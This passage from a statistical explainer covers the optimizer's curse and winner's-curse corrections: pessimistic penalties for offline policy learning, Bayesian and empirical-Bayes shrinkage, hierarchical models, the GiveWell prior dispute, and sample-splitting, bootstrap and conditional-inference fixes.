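This is 50% for two options with one of them well measured, and 99.6% for ten options with five well measured. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule usually has a smaller bound than the greedy rule as well, for the same reason.

These comparisons are of bounds, so simulations were also used to measure the rules' actual regret. With two options, pessimism and optimism were each best in half of the problems. When a random half or quarter of the options were well measured, the share of problems in which pessimism was best quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew.

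Other simulations used 100 options with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the best or tenth-best option supplied 30% of the data and the others shared the rest equally, the pessimistic rule had the lowest regret. When the best option or the ten best options had almost no data, the optimistic rule did. A rule that wins in most problems can still have a higher average regret, because it may do much worse in the few it loses. The result also assumes that chance decides which options get measured. A company that tests only its cheapest ideas may have plenty of data on the poor options and none on the good ones.

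### Is pessimism optimal?

Two papers from 2020, by Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare and by Jin, Yang and Wang, argued that pessimism is an optimal choice for learning from fixed data. Xiao and colleagues wrote that their findings challenge this claim. They proved that all three rules are nearly optimal in the worst case, but that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, another reasonable rule has many times less regret on some problem, and the ratio of their regrets has no upper limit as the data grow.

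This second result matters less in practice than it seems to, because it concerns ratios of regrets. The proof uses two options whose values differ by much more than the errors. With 100 observations of each, the greedy rule picks the wrong one less than once in a trillion cases. A rule that leans toward the right option reduces regret by an enormous factor, but the regret is negligible under either rule.

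Xiao and colleagues then propose a criterion that does favor pessimism. It divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, even for someone who knows which option is best. Pessimism does well by this standard because of a short argument. Let $b_i$ be the penalty for option $i$, $a$ the best option and $p$ the pessimistic choice. If every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, then

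$$\mu_p\;\ge\;\hat\mu_p-b_p\;\ge\;\hat\mu_a-b_a\;\ge\;\mu_a-2b_a.$$

The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle one holds because $p$ has the highest lower bound. Regret is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best option, however noisy the others are. Under the new criterion, the pessimistic rule's score is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of observations. The greedy and optimistic rules' scores can exceed this bound by any factor. Xiao and colleagues take the result to characterize pessimism as the right rule for someone who wants low regret whenever it is possible to estimate the best option's value well from the data.

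Jin and colleagues, writing after this criticism, again call pessimism minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a substantially better worst case. They consider only data that cover the best policy well, in that the earlier decisions followed its recommendation with probability at least $C$ in every kind of case. Any method's worst-case regret is then at least $0.12\sqrt{d/(Cn)}$, where $d$ is the Natarajan dimension of the policy class, and pessimism matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

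The two sets of theorems are compatible because they take the worst case over different problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the amount of data for each option and let any option be the best, including the one with the least data. Jin and colleagues rule out that last case but allow any amount of data on the inferior policies, however little, and greedy rules fail when that data is scarce. The disagreement is over which problems people face. Records of experienced doctors' decisions probably cover good treatments well, but in a search for a new material, where most candidates are untried, the data may not cover the good ones at all.

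### Penalties based on each policy's variance

With policies, the number of observations is usually the same for all, but the variance of their outcomes may differ. Maurer and Pontil proposed sample variance penalization, which picks the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i-\lambda\,\frac{\hat\sigma_i}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of policy $i$'s observed outcomes. The method follows from their empirical Bernstein inequality. One part of the Bernstein penalty is the same for every policy and affects only the forecast. The other part is the policy's own standard error multiplied by $\sqrt{2\ln(2N/\delta)}$, so a larger class calls for a larger $\lambda$ and shifts the choice toward policies with steadier outcomes. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, notes that using the observed variance in place of the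 true one adds relatively little to the penalty.

In Maurer and Pontil's simplest example, one option always yields 1/2, and the other yields 1 with a probability slightly below 1/2 and otherwise 0. If the second option's average yield is 0.01 lower, a greedy rule with 2,500 observations picks it about 16% of the time. A penalty of 2.5 standard errors reduces this to about 0.02%. Maurer and Pontil prove that the greedy rule's regret in such cases can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, while a variance penalty makes it shrink as $1/n$.

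They also ran a simulation with 500 options whose averages and variances were random and unrelated. With $\lambda=2.5$, the penalty consistently lowered regret for samples of 10 to 500 observations, but they call the advantage small. Even this $\lambda$ is below the 4.45 that the theory requires for a guarantee with a 5% failure probability across 500 options.

The method does worse than a greedy rule if the better options also have higher variances. Maurer and Pontil call this a "somewhat unnatural situation", but it may be common in venture capital or drug development, where a few large successes account for much of the value.

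### Learning from logged decisions

Differences in precision are much larger when the data come from someone else's decisions. An analyst who uses a website's log to evaluate a new policy weights each outcome by the new policy's probability of taking the logged action, divided by the website's probability of taking it. Policies that resemble the website's own have weights near 1 and precise estimates, while those that favor rarely shown advertisements have a few very large weights and noisy estimates. A search for the highest estimate tends to select policies with noisy estimates.

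Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, apply a variance penalty to this problem. Their method, called POEM, limits each weight to a maximum $M$, calculates each policy's average weighted outcome, and subtracts $\lambda$ times its standard error. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) summarizes the bound behind the method, leaving out constants, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_\pi^2\,\mathcal C}{n}}+\frac{\mathcal C}{n},$$

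where $\mathcal C$ is the complexity of the policy class and $\hat\sigma_\pi^2$ the observed variance of policy $\pi$'s weighted outcomes. The complexity multiplies each policy's own variance, so searching a richer class should make the analyst more reluctant to depart from the logged decisions. In practice, Swaminathan and Joachims chose $\lambda$ by testing several values on a quarter of the data they had set aside.

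POEM was tested on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. A model trained on 5% of the data suggested labels, and the learning methods received only the number of wrong labels, not which ones were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item over ten runs.

| Dataset | Logged decisions | No penalty | Variance penalty | Trained on all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
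| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

The penalty helped on all four datasets, by between 0.3% and 22%, and the differences were statistically significant. But most of the improvement over the logged decisions came from learning itself, since it appeared without any penalty. The benefit also depended on the optimization algorithm. On the Scene dataset, the penalty reduced errors by 2% with one algorithm and by 25% with another, so part of the gain may come from easier optimization rather than protection against noise.

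A very large $\lambda$ can have the opposite of its intended effect and select a policy about which the log contains no information. If a policy would never have taken any of the logged actions, all its weighted outcomes are zero, so its estimated value and observed variance are zero, and so is its score. This policy has the highest score when $\lambda$ is large enough to push every other policy's score below zero. Swaminathan and Joachims advise keeping $\lambda$ small enough that the logged policy's score stays positive.

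### Penalties based on coverage

Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the penalty from the probabilities of the logged actions. For case $t$, let $e_t$ be the probability that the logged policy had of taking the action that the new policy would take. The penalty is a multiple $\beta$ of the largest of three terms, of which a typical one is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^n\frac{1}{e_t}}.$$

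With 10,000 cases, this term is 0.014 for a policy whose actions always had a 50% chance of being taken and 0.1 for one whose actions had a 1% chance. It is large for poorly covered policies even if their actions never appear in the log. The method also avoids the bias that limiting the weights would cause. Its regret is at most twice the best policy's penalty. If the best policy is poorly covered, regret is also at most any other policy's shortfall from the best plus twice that other policy's penalty.

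$\beta$ accounts for the complexity of the class, and the theory requires very cautious values. For two actions, a Natarajan dimension of 11 and 10,000 cases, $\beta$ must be at least 156 for a failure probability of 5%. Jin and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 10 in their simulations with ten actions.

The simulations matched the conditions in Xiao and colleagues' bounds. When the log covered the best actions well, pessimism did better than the greedy method. When coverage alternated between good and poor actions, a small penalty helped but a large one did harm. When the log rarely contained the best actions, both methods did badly.

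Jin and colleagues also converted 33 real classification datasets into decision problems. An adaptive algorithm collected the data, and they chose $\beta$ by cross-validation. Pessimism beat the greedy method on many of these problems. The gain was largest when the algorithm had reduced its exploration of poor-looking actions moderately fast, and the two methods performed about equally when it had kept exploring widely.

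### A penalty that ordinary learning software can use

Variance penalties are hard to optimize because they contain the square root of a sum over all the data. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, replace them with a penalty that splits into separate amounts for each case. For a policy that picks one action per case, it is

$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n\frac{1}{e_t}.$$

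The penalty is $2\beta$ for an action that the logged policy took half the time and $100\beta$ for one that it took 1% of the time. The analyst adds these penalties to the data and runs any standard algorithm for cost-sensitive classification. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than with a variance penalty.

The best $\beta$ again depends on the class size $N$. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the full bound adds $\ln(N/\delta)/(\beta n)$ to the penalty above. If $L$ is the average of $1/e_t$, the sum of the two is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{\ln(N/\delta)/(nL)}$. The added term is the same for every policy, so it can't change the ranking directly, but a larger $N$ raises the best $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ can change the ranking.

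Wang and colleagues compared the methods on four classification datasets under 24 conditions each, with 50 runs per condition. Their simpler penalty improved on using no penalty in 99.5% of the comparisons, with a median improvement of 11.7%. The variance penalty had a median improvement of 19.1%, but it worked with only one of the two learning algorithms and was about ten times slower. When each penalty used its best algorithm, the simpler penalty did better in 26% of the conditions. For decisions on a continuous scale, such as prices, the median improvements were 15.8% for the simpler penalty and 25.2% for the variance penalty where both were usable.

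One paper recommends always using pessimism when learning from logged data. Xiao and colleagues' results show that this can't be right for every problem, yet the penalty helped in the paper's experiments even when the logs came from deliberately bad policies. The number of actions probably explains why. A greedy rule needs all the bad actions to be well measured, but a bad policy tends to repeat a few of them and leaves many others with as little data as the good ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the data were also partly artificial, because they came from fully labeled datasets.

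### Pessimism inside the estimate

Logarithmic smoothing, the newer method of Sakhi and colleagues, subtracts the same penalty, $\ln(N/\delta)/(\lambda n)$, from every policy's estimate. For a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty therefore does not affect the choice, and the analyst picks the policy with the highest smoothed estimate. The method is still pessimistic, because smoothing lowers the estimates most for policies with large weights.

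Search breadth can still change the choice through $\lambda$. Sakhi and colleagues' regret bound suggests setting it to $\sqrt{2\ln(2N/\delta)/n}$, which grows with the number of policies, $N$. Suppose the logged policy succeeds half the time, and a new policy always takes an action that appears in 10% of the log and succeeds 60% of the time. With $n = 10{,}000$ cases and a failure probability of $\delta = 0.05$, the smoothed estimates average 0.49 for the logged policy and 0.53 for the new one if they are the only two candidates. If they are two of a million candidates, the averages are 0.49 and 0.47, so the logged policy ranks higher.

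In 110 tests on 11 datasets, Sakhi and colleagues had each method choose among the logged policy, an ideal policy and two policies learned from the log. Only the methods without pessimism ever picked a policy worse than the logged one. Smoothing found the best policy more often than the other pessimistic methods, whose looser bounds made them keep the logged policy more often than necessary. In 200 further tests, a version for large policy classes achieved on average 37% of the possible improvement over the logged policy, and its bound guaranteed 26% in advance.

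## Does a Bayesian need a correction that grows with the search?

A Bayesian correction can remove all of the average inflation without using the number of candidates, but it needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for how widely the candidates' true values vary. If the prior is wrong, some inflation may remain, and it can grow as the number of candidates increases.

### Choosing by posterior mean

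In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler propose treating estimates as noisy evidence, a method they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst states a prior for the true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. This gives a posterior distribution for each true value, whose average is the posterior mean. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest posterior mean and forecasts that number, not the raw estimate.

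If the prior and the description of the errors are right, the expected disappointment is zero. To prove it, let $V$ be the full list of estimates, $\hat\mu_i=E[\mu_i\mid V]$ the posterior mean of option $i$, and $k$ the chosen option. The estimates determine the choice, so once $V$ is known, $k$ is a fixed option and $\hat\mu_k$ a fixed number. Therefore

$$E[\mu_k-\hat\mu_k\mid V]=\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_k=0.$$

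This is true for every list of estimates, so it is also true on average. The proof works for any number of options.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the choice is the best possible on average. Any other rule based on the same estimates picks some option $j$ whose average true value is $\hat\mu_j$, which can't exceed $\hat\mu_k$. So with the right prior, no penalty for search breadth can improve the average result.

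### The normal case

Suppose the true values are independent and normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $t$, and the errors are independent and normal with standard error $s$. The posterior mean is

$$\hat\mu_i=m+\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,(V_i-m).$$

The fraction is the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences. The formula keeps only that share of the estimate's distance from the average, an adjustment called shrinkage. $N$ does not appear in the formula.

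The amount removed from the winner still grows with $N$, because the winner of a wider search has a more extreme estimate. The estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$. If $a_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal variables (1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred), the winner's estimate averages $a_N\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ above $m$. This divides into

$$\underbrace{a_N\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}}_{\text{true value gained}}\;+\;\underbrace{a_N\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}}_{\text{inflation}}.$$

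Both parts grow like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, in the fixed ratio $t^2$ to $s^2$.

For example, suppose a firm's possible projects have true values with a standard deviation of \$30,000, and its estimates have a standard error of \$40,000. Shrinkage then keeps 36% of each estimate's distance from the average. The amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars above the average project.

| Projects compared | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Inflation, all removed by shrinkage |
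|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 28 | 49 |
| 100 | 125 | 45 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 58 | 104 |
| 100,000 | 219 | 79 | 140 |

Widening the search improves the chosen project even though it makes the raw forecast less accurate. Going from 100 projects to 1,000 adds about \$13,000 of true value, so it is worthwhile only if each extra project costs less than about \$15 to evaluate. Measuring the original 100 projects four times as thoroughly would halve the standard error and raise the winner's true value from \$45,000 to about \$63,000, a larger gain than the wider search provides.

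Like a penalty, shrinkage can reorder the candidates only if their estimates differ in precision. In the earlier example, candidate A has an estimate of 10 with standard error 1, candidate B has an estimate of 13 with standard error 2, and a pessimist switches from B to A once the search is wide enough. A Bayesian whose prior has mean zero and standard deviation $t$ prefers A if $t$ is below 3 and B if $t$ is above 3, however many other candidates there are.

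### Why the posterior ignores selection

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a posterior distribution is the same whether the analyst named the candidate in advance or picked it for its high estimate, because the posterior already takes all the data into account. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, demonstrates this with simulated drug tests. The true effects had a standard deviation of 1 and the errors a standard deviation of 2, so the posterior mean should be one-fifth of the estimate. Senn picked one of ten drugs at random in 500 runs, and picked the drug with the highest estimate in another 500. The slope of the line that predicts true effects from estimates was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. Winners had higher estimates, but an estimate of 4, for example, predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

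Selection based on the estimate cancels out in Bayes' rule. Suppose a company looks only at experiments whose estimates exceed a threshold. Whether an estimate passes depends on the estimate alone, so for a given estimate the selection multiplies the probability of every possible true value by the same factor. The factor drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove this for the experiments Meta runs on its products in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*.

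An investor with the right prior can evaluate a bank's best backtested trading strategy without knowing how many the bank tried, provided the strategies' true values and errors are independent. The investor does need to know how widely true Sharpe ratios vary among such strategies and how noisy the backtest is.

The cancellation fails when several estimates are of the same true value. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) gives the example of a single treatment with 200 measurements. Someone splits the measurements at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest group average, which is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. A Bayesian who sees all ten groups would use all 200 measurements, but one who sees only the highest average must allow for its being the highest of ten. Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction for product tests. A company needs no extra adjustment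 if it tests many different changes and launches the best, but it does need one if it tests a single change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests.

### What the guarantee averages over

Bayesian shrinkage and penalties that contain $N$ offer different guarantees. A penalty such as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N/\delta)}$ works for every set of true values, including the least favorable one, where all candidates are equally good. The Bayesian guarantee is an average over sets of true values drawn from the prior, so the forecast can be systematically wrong for a particular set.

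Suppose the firm's 1,000 projects are all equally good, but its prior still has a standard deviation of \$30,000. The highest estimate will average about \$130,000 above the truth. Shrinkage reduces this error to \$47,000 but can't remove it, because the firm still treats 36% of it as a real difference between projects.

Such a set of projects is practically impossible under the firm's prior, which implies, before anyone has measured anything, that the best of 1,000 projects is truly worth about \$97,000 more than the average one, give or take \$11,000. Dawid called this an "unreasonable determinism" in the standard priors. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, similarly points out that a prior can be vague about one drug's effect and still be "infinitely informative" about the distribution of all drugs' effects. An analyst would need a very large number of true effects to learn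 that distribution from experience. When Senn sampled from a normal distribution, even 1,000 draws reproduced its shape only fairly well. Someone who already knew the distribution of drug effects would learn almost nothing more about it from the nine losers in a test of ten, which is why their results don't affect the winner's posterior.

Errors in the prior have different consequences depending on which part is wrong:

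- **The mean.** If the firm overestimates the value of its average project by \$10,000, its forecast for the winner is \$6,400 too high. This error is the same for ten projects and for a million.
- **The spread.** If the firm assumes a standard deviation of \$60,000 when the real one is \$30,000, shrinkage keeps 69% of the estimate when it should keep 36%. The forecast is then \$26,000 too high with ten projects and \$54,000 too high with 1,000. About half of the inflation remains at every breadth, so the error grows like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A prior that is too narrow makes the forecast too low by an amount that grows in the same way.
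- **The tails.** If the errors have a power-law tail with index 3, the best of a million projects has an estimate of around \$3.2 million, nearly all of it error. Shrinkage for normal errors would still forecast about \$1.2 million. This mistake grows like $N^{1/3}$.

A Bayesian who knew about the power-law errors would instead shrink an estimate of \$3.2 million almost to the value of the average project, because true values that high are almost impossible under a normal prior, while large errors are merely rare. If the true values have power-law tails and the errors are normal, the same estimate almost certainly reflects a high true value and needs hardly any shrinkage. The winner's estimate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

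According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, people generally choose priors that are too wide because they express ignorance with a flat distribution. An extremely flat prior removes almost none of the optimizer's curse. Dawid told Senn's readers that selecting a winner can make Bayesian conclusions far more sensitive to the prior than usual, so a routine choice of prior may produce results nobody should believe.

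### Learning the prior from the candidates

The analyst can often estimate the prior from the candidates themselves, a method called empirical Bayes. In the normal case, the average of all the estimates is an estimate of $m$. Their variance is an estimate of $t^2+s^2$, so subtracting the known $s^2$ leaves an estimate of $t^2$.

A wide search makes this much more accurate. The estimates for the firm's projects have a variance of 2,500 (in thousands of dollars, squared), of which 900 comes from real differences. With ten projects, the observed variance has a standard error of about 1,180, so the analyst can hardly tell whether the projects differ at all. With 1,000 projects, the standard error is about 110. The resulting uncertainty in the winner's forecast is about \$11,000 with 100 projects and \$5,000 with 1,000, even though the inflation is larger with 1,000. If the analyst has the shape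 of the distributions right, a broad search provides the data needed to correct for the inflation it causes.

Tweedie's formula, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, doesn't require a normal prior. Let $f(v)$ be the density of the estimates, meaning how common estimates near $v$ are across all candidates. If the errors are normal with standard error $s$, the posterior mean is

$$E[\mu\mid V=v]=v+s^2\,\frac{f'(v)}{f(v)}.$$

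To derive it, write $g$ for the prior density and $\varphi_s$ for the density of the errors, so that $f(v)=\int\varphi_s(v-\mu)\,g(\mu)\,d\mu$. The derivative of $\varphi_s(v-\mu)$ with respect to $v$ is $-\frac{v-\mu}{s^2}\varphi_s(v-\mu)$. Differentiating $f$ therefore gives

$$f'(v)=\frac{E[\mu\mid V=v]-v}{s^2}\,f(v),$$

and rearranging gives the formula. The prior has disappeared, and what remains is the distribution of the estimates, which the analyst can observe.

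The correction depends on how steeply the density of estimates falls. If estimates of 10 are much more common than estimates of 11, a candidate estimated at 11 is probably an overestimated 10 or less. If the density falls slowly, as with a power-law tail, there are few lower candidates that could be overestimated as 11, so the formula removes little.

The method is weakest for the winner, because the winner has the most extreme estimate. No other estimates lie beyond it and few lie near it, so the slope is hardest to measure where the correction matters most. Analysts have to assume a shape for the tail, and a large number of ordinary candidates does little to test that assumption. Missing failures also cause errors, because a prior estimated only from the strategies that a bank kept makes strategies look better than they are. Someone who already had the right prior could ignore the discarded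 strategies.

### Hierarchical models

Smith and Winkler also recommend a hierarchical model, which represents uncertainty about the prior by placing a second prior on its parameters. Each estimate then moves toward a weighted mix of the analyst's initial expectation and the average of all the estimates.

The number of candidates now affects the winner's posterior mean, but it can raise it as well as lower it. Senn supposes that a chemist tests several compounds from one family, whose true effects are correlated. One compound has an estimate of 3 and the others average 1. The prior mean is 0, the true effects have a total variance of 1, and the errors have a variance of 0.5. A compound tested alone would have a posterior mean of 2. If a quarter of the variance in true effects comes from differences within families, Senn's formula lowers this to 1.89 with two compounds, 1.78 with five and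 1.67 with 100. If three-quarters does, testing 100 compounds raises it to 2.19, because the others show that the family is better than expected and a compound can easily differ from its family's average. Given the same estimates, the posterior mean is the same whether or not the compound was selected for having the highest one.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that hierarchical models can replace the usual corrections for multiple comparisons, which widen the confidence intervals as the number of comparisons grows but don't change the estimates. A hierarchical model moves the estimates toward each other. In the normal case, this multiplies the difference between two candidates, measured in standard errors, by $1/\sqrt{1+s^2/t^2}$. For the firm's projects, a gap of 2 standard errors becomes 1.2.

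One of their examples is a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in eight schools. The largest estimated gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The hierarchical model reduced this to 11 points, because the schools' estimates varied about as much as they would by chance alone.

Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 such studies in which the true gains had a standard deviation of 5 points. Without correction, 7% of the comparisons between schools were statistically significant, and only 63% of these had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant and 89% of these had the right sign. At least one significant difference appeared in 47% of the studies without correction and in 5% with the model. The model estimated the spread of the true gains from the eight schools in each study, so it had no more information than the uncorrected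 analysis. But the simulated gains came from a normal distribution, as the model assumed, so the test provides little evidence about how well the model works when its prior has the wrong shape.

### The dispute over charity evaluation

GiveWell looks for highly effective charities and compares programs whose benefits range from well measured to speculative. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was skeptical of estimates that give a program astronomical expected value. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser (2011) considers one such estimate, for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He argues that some skepticism is justified, and that the solution is "rather straightforward": combine the estimate with an appropriate prior. Several commenters asked where the prior would come from.

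The choice of prior can reverse the ranking of two charities. Suppose a well-studied charity has an estimated benefit of 250 with a standard error of 50, and a speculative one has an estimated benefit of 800 with a standard error of 200. If the true benefits of both kinds of charity have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, the posterior means are 200 and 160, so the well-studied charity ranks higher. If the standard deviation for speculative charities is instead 400, the second posterior mean is 640, and the speculative charity ranks first. Randomized trials provide some evidence on well-studied charities, but nobody has a collection of past speculative projects with known results.

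A former GiveWell analyst objected in 2019 that this is the normal situation when charities involve poorly understood uncertainty. On this view, we don't have to represent ignorance as a probability distribution, and inventing one makes the problem seem solved when it isn't. The analyst recommended examining a decision with several models, fully trusting none of them, and testing assumptions where possible. GiveWell replied that it had looked for a numerical adjustment but hadn't found a promising one, and that it relied on closer scrutiny of its research.

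Defenders of the Bayesian method answered that other methods of choosing have the same problem. If a donor picks the charity that looks good under the largest number of models, the winner will tend to be one that happened to do well under those models. A donor who doesn't state a prior still uses one in effect, since ranking charities by their raw estimates gives the same result as an extremely wide prior. Some suggested trying a range of reasonable priors and favoring charities that do well under all of them. In the example above, this would show that the choice depends on the spread of speculative benefits, but not which spread is right.

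Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions come from, and proposes a method without them. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value $q$ and picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors with its true value still reaching $q$, which is the option with the highest $(V_i-q)/s_i$. For candidates A and B, a minimum of 5 favors A (5 standard errors against 4) and a minimum of 8 favors B (2.5 against 2). This replaces the prior with a requirement that the decision-maker may find easier to state. But it doesn't correct for the search, because in a wide search the option with the largest apparent safety margin will tend to be one whose estimate is too high.

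Both sides of the charity dispute accept the mathematics. The objection is strongest for one-off, speculative projects and weakest where an organization has made thousands of similar decisions and can check the results.

### Evidence from online experiments

Technology companies are in this second position. They run thousands of randomized tests of product changes, launch the changes that test well, and want to know how much the launches achieved in total.

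Lee and Shen's method from 2018 corrects this total without a prior. Mudd and colleagues describe it as a frequentist estimator that puts estimated quantities in place of the unknown ones, and uses resampling to obtain confidence intervals. The size of the problem is easy to calculate for normal errors. If a change with true effect $\mu$ launches only when its estimate exceeds a threshold $c$, the test adds on average

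$$s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\right)$$

to the overestimate of the total, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For a useless change and a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, this is 0.058 standard errors per test. Only one such test in 40 leads to a launch, so each useless change that launches looks 2.3 standard errors better than it is. The overestimate of the total is a sum over tests, so it grows in proportion to their number. The correction still depends on the true effects, which the analyst can only estimate.

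Mudd and colleagues wanted to correct individual experiments too. They compared three methods: taking the estimate at face value, shrinking every estimate with one normal prior ("global" shrinkage), and their own "hybrid" shrinkage. The hybrid method estimates a typical variance $\tau$ from past experiments, then gives each experiment its own prior variance,

$$\frac{V_i^2+\tau}{4},$$

with a prior mean of zero. A larger estimate produces a wider prior and therefore a smaller percentage reduction. For extremely large estimates, even the absolute reduction approaches zero, which protects rare big successes.

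In simulations with 10,000 experiments and a correct prior, global shrinkage removed the selection bias entirely, whatever the threshold. When the prior mean was wrong, global shrinkage performed worse the further the true effects were from that mean. When the true effects had very heavy tails, it did worse than no correction. Hybrid shrinkage did better than no correction in all these cases, but was less accurate than global shrinkage when the normal prior was right or nearly right.

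Another simulation selected changes by two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but analyzed only one. Selection then no longer cancels out of Bayes' rule, because a good result for clicks is evidence about revenue that the analysis leaves out. Global shrinkage reduced the estimates too much when the two true effects were strongly correlated. The hybrid method had less bias in those cases but a larger average squared error.

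The real-world test used 167 experiments at Meta, each with about 940 units (which could be groups of users or advertisers). Meta had repeated every experiment with the same change and a new sample, so the second result could be used to check the first.

| Method | Average absolute difference from the repeat, in percentage points | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0.128 | 92% |
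| Global shrinkage | 0.112 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.101 | 91% |

The coverage figures come from *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the same work. Hybrid shrinkage reduced the average difference by 21% and global shrinkage by 12%. The repeats have their own errors, which no method can predict, so accuracy about the true effects probably improved more. But the face-value intervals also worked well, which suggests that selection was mild in this sample and that much of the gain may be the ordinary benefit of shrinking noisy estimates.

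The hybrid formula also has a limit that matters for very broad searches. It removes

$$\frac{4s^2|V_i|}{V_i^2+\tau+4s^2}$$

from an estimate, which is always less than one standard error. For the firm with 1,000 normally distributed projects, the winner's estimate of \$162,000 needs a reduction of \$104,000, and the hybrid method would remove only \$31,000. It would do much better than global shrinkage if a few projects were truly exceptional. Repeated experiments can show a company which of these situations it is in, but only if they include enough of the extreme winners.

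## Can fresh data replace a penalty?

Fresh data can replace a penalty for search breadth in forecasting how well the chosen option will do, but not in choosing the option. Suppose a firm picks the best-looking of 100 projects and then commissions a new study of that project alone. The new estimate is right on average whether the firm searched 100 projects or a million, because its error did not affect which project the firm picked.

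In symbols, let $k$ be the chosen option and $V'_k$ a new unbiased estimate of it, independent of the data behind the choice. Then

$$E[V'_k\mid k]=\mu_k.$$

For the new data, the winner is an option named in advance. A lower confidence bound with a 5% failure rate needs the ordinary penalty of 1.64 standard errors, and $N$ doesn't appear in it. (This covers one use of the new data. If the firm re-measures several projects and picks the best again, selection starts over.)

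The new study can't correct a bad choice, because it provides no information about which of the other 99 projects was really the best. But if it shows that the winner is worth less than a default option of known value, the firm can drop the winner.

### Holding data back

An analyst who can't collect new data can split the existing data, choosing with one part and measuring with the other. The forecast is again unbiased, but the choice gets worse. In the earlier example of 100 projects, the winner was truly worth \$45,000 more than the average project. Choosing with half the data raises the standard error of each estimate from \$40,000 to about \$57,000 and lowers the winner's true advantage to \$35,000. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) ran simulations based on a job-training experiment at 13 sites and found that splitting the data in half lowered the average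 benefit of the chosen site by more than 25%. A new study of the winner alone avoids this loss and costs 1% as much as the original 100 studies.

Splitting the data is worthwhile for the forecast even in narrow searches. A forecast from the held-out half needs a penalty of $1.64\sqrt2$, or 2.33, full-data standard errors, however many candidates were searched. An analyst who uses all the data both to choose a candidate and to forecast its value needs about the same penalty for five equally good candidates and 3.28 standard errors for a hundred.

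Cross-fitting uses each half of the data for both choosing and measuring. The analyst chooses on half A and measures on half B, then swaps the halves and averages the two measurements. The two choices may differ, so the average describes the typical result of choosing with half the data. A winner chosen with all the data tends to be better, so if the analyst adopts that one, the average is slightly too low as a forecast.

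Suppose two treatments differ by 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome and each has 50 participants. A formula in Berman and colleagues implies that the worse treatment wins 16% of the time in the full data and 24% of the time in half the data. On average, the cross-fitted forecast for the full-data winner is 0.016 standard deviations too low, while the uncorrected forecast is 0.048 too high.

### Bootstrap correction

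The bootstrap estimates the inflation without setting any data aside. The analyst draws many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and picks a winner in each. The averages in the original data serve as the true values, so the simulated inflation in each sample is the winner's average in that sample minus its average in the original data. The analyst subtracts the mean of these simulated values from the forecast.

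Like Russo and Zou's resampling, the bootstrap treats chance differences between candidates as real, so it removes too little of the inflation when the candidates are equally good. For two equally good candidates with normal errors, the inflation is 0.56 standard errors, of which the bootstrap removes 0.40 on average.

Drawing smaller samples makes the correction larger, but the right size depends on the unknown gap between the candidates. One rule that Berman and colleagues tried draws only 7 observations from a data set of 100. This simulates an experiment whose errors are almost four times too large, and the correction tended to be too large as well. Other versions first test whether the candidates are tied and, if they seem to be, simulate a tie.

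### Using the fact that the winner won

Andrews and colleagues correct the forecast with a calculation based on the runner-up. With independent normal errors, an option can win only if its estimate is higher than the runner-up's estimate $L$. Given that it won, its estimate $x$ therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below $L$ cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value $\mu$ that would make $x$ the median of this truncated distribution. With a standard error of 1, it solves

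$$\frac{\Phi(\mu-x)}{\Phi(\mu-L)}=\frac12.$$

The estimate from this conditional inference is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever option won. If the winner is far ahead, the denominator is close to 1 and the solution is close to $x$, so the correction is small, but it can be very large when the runner-up is close behind.

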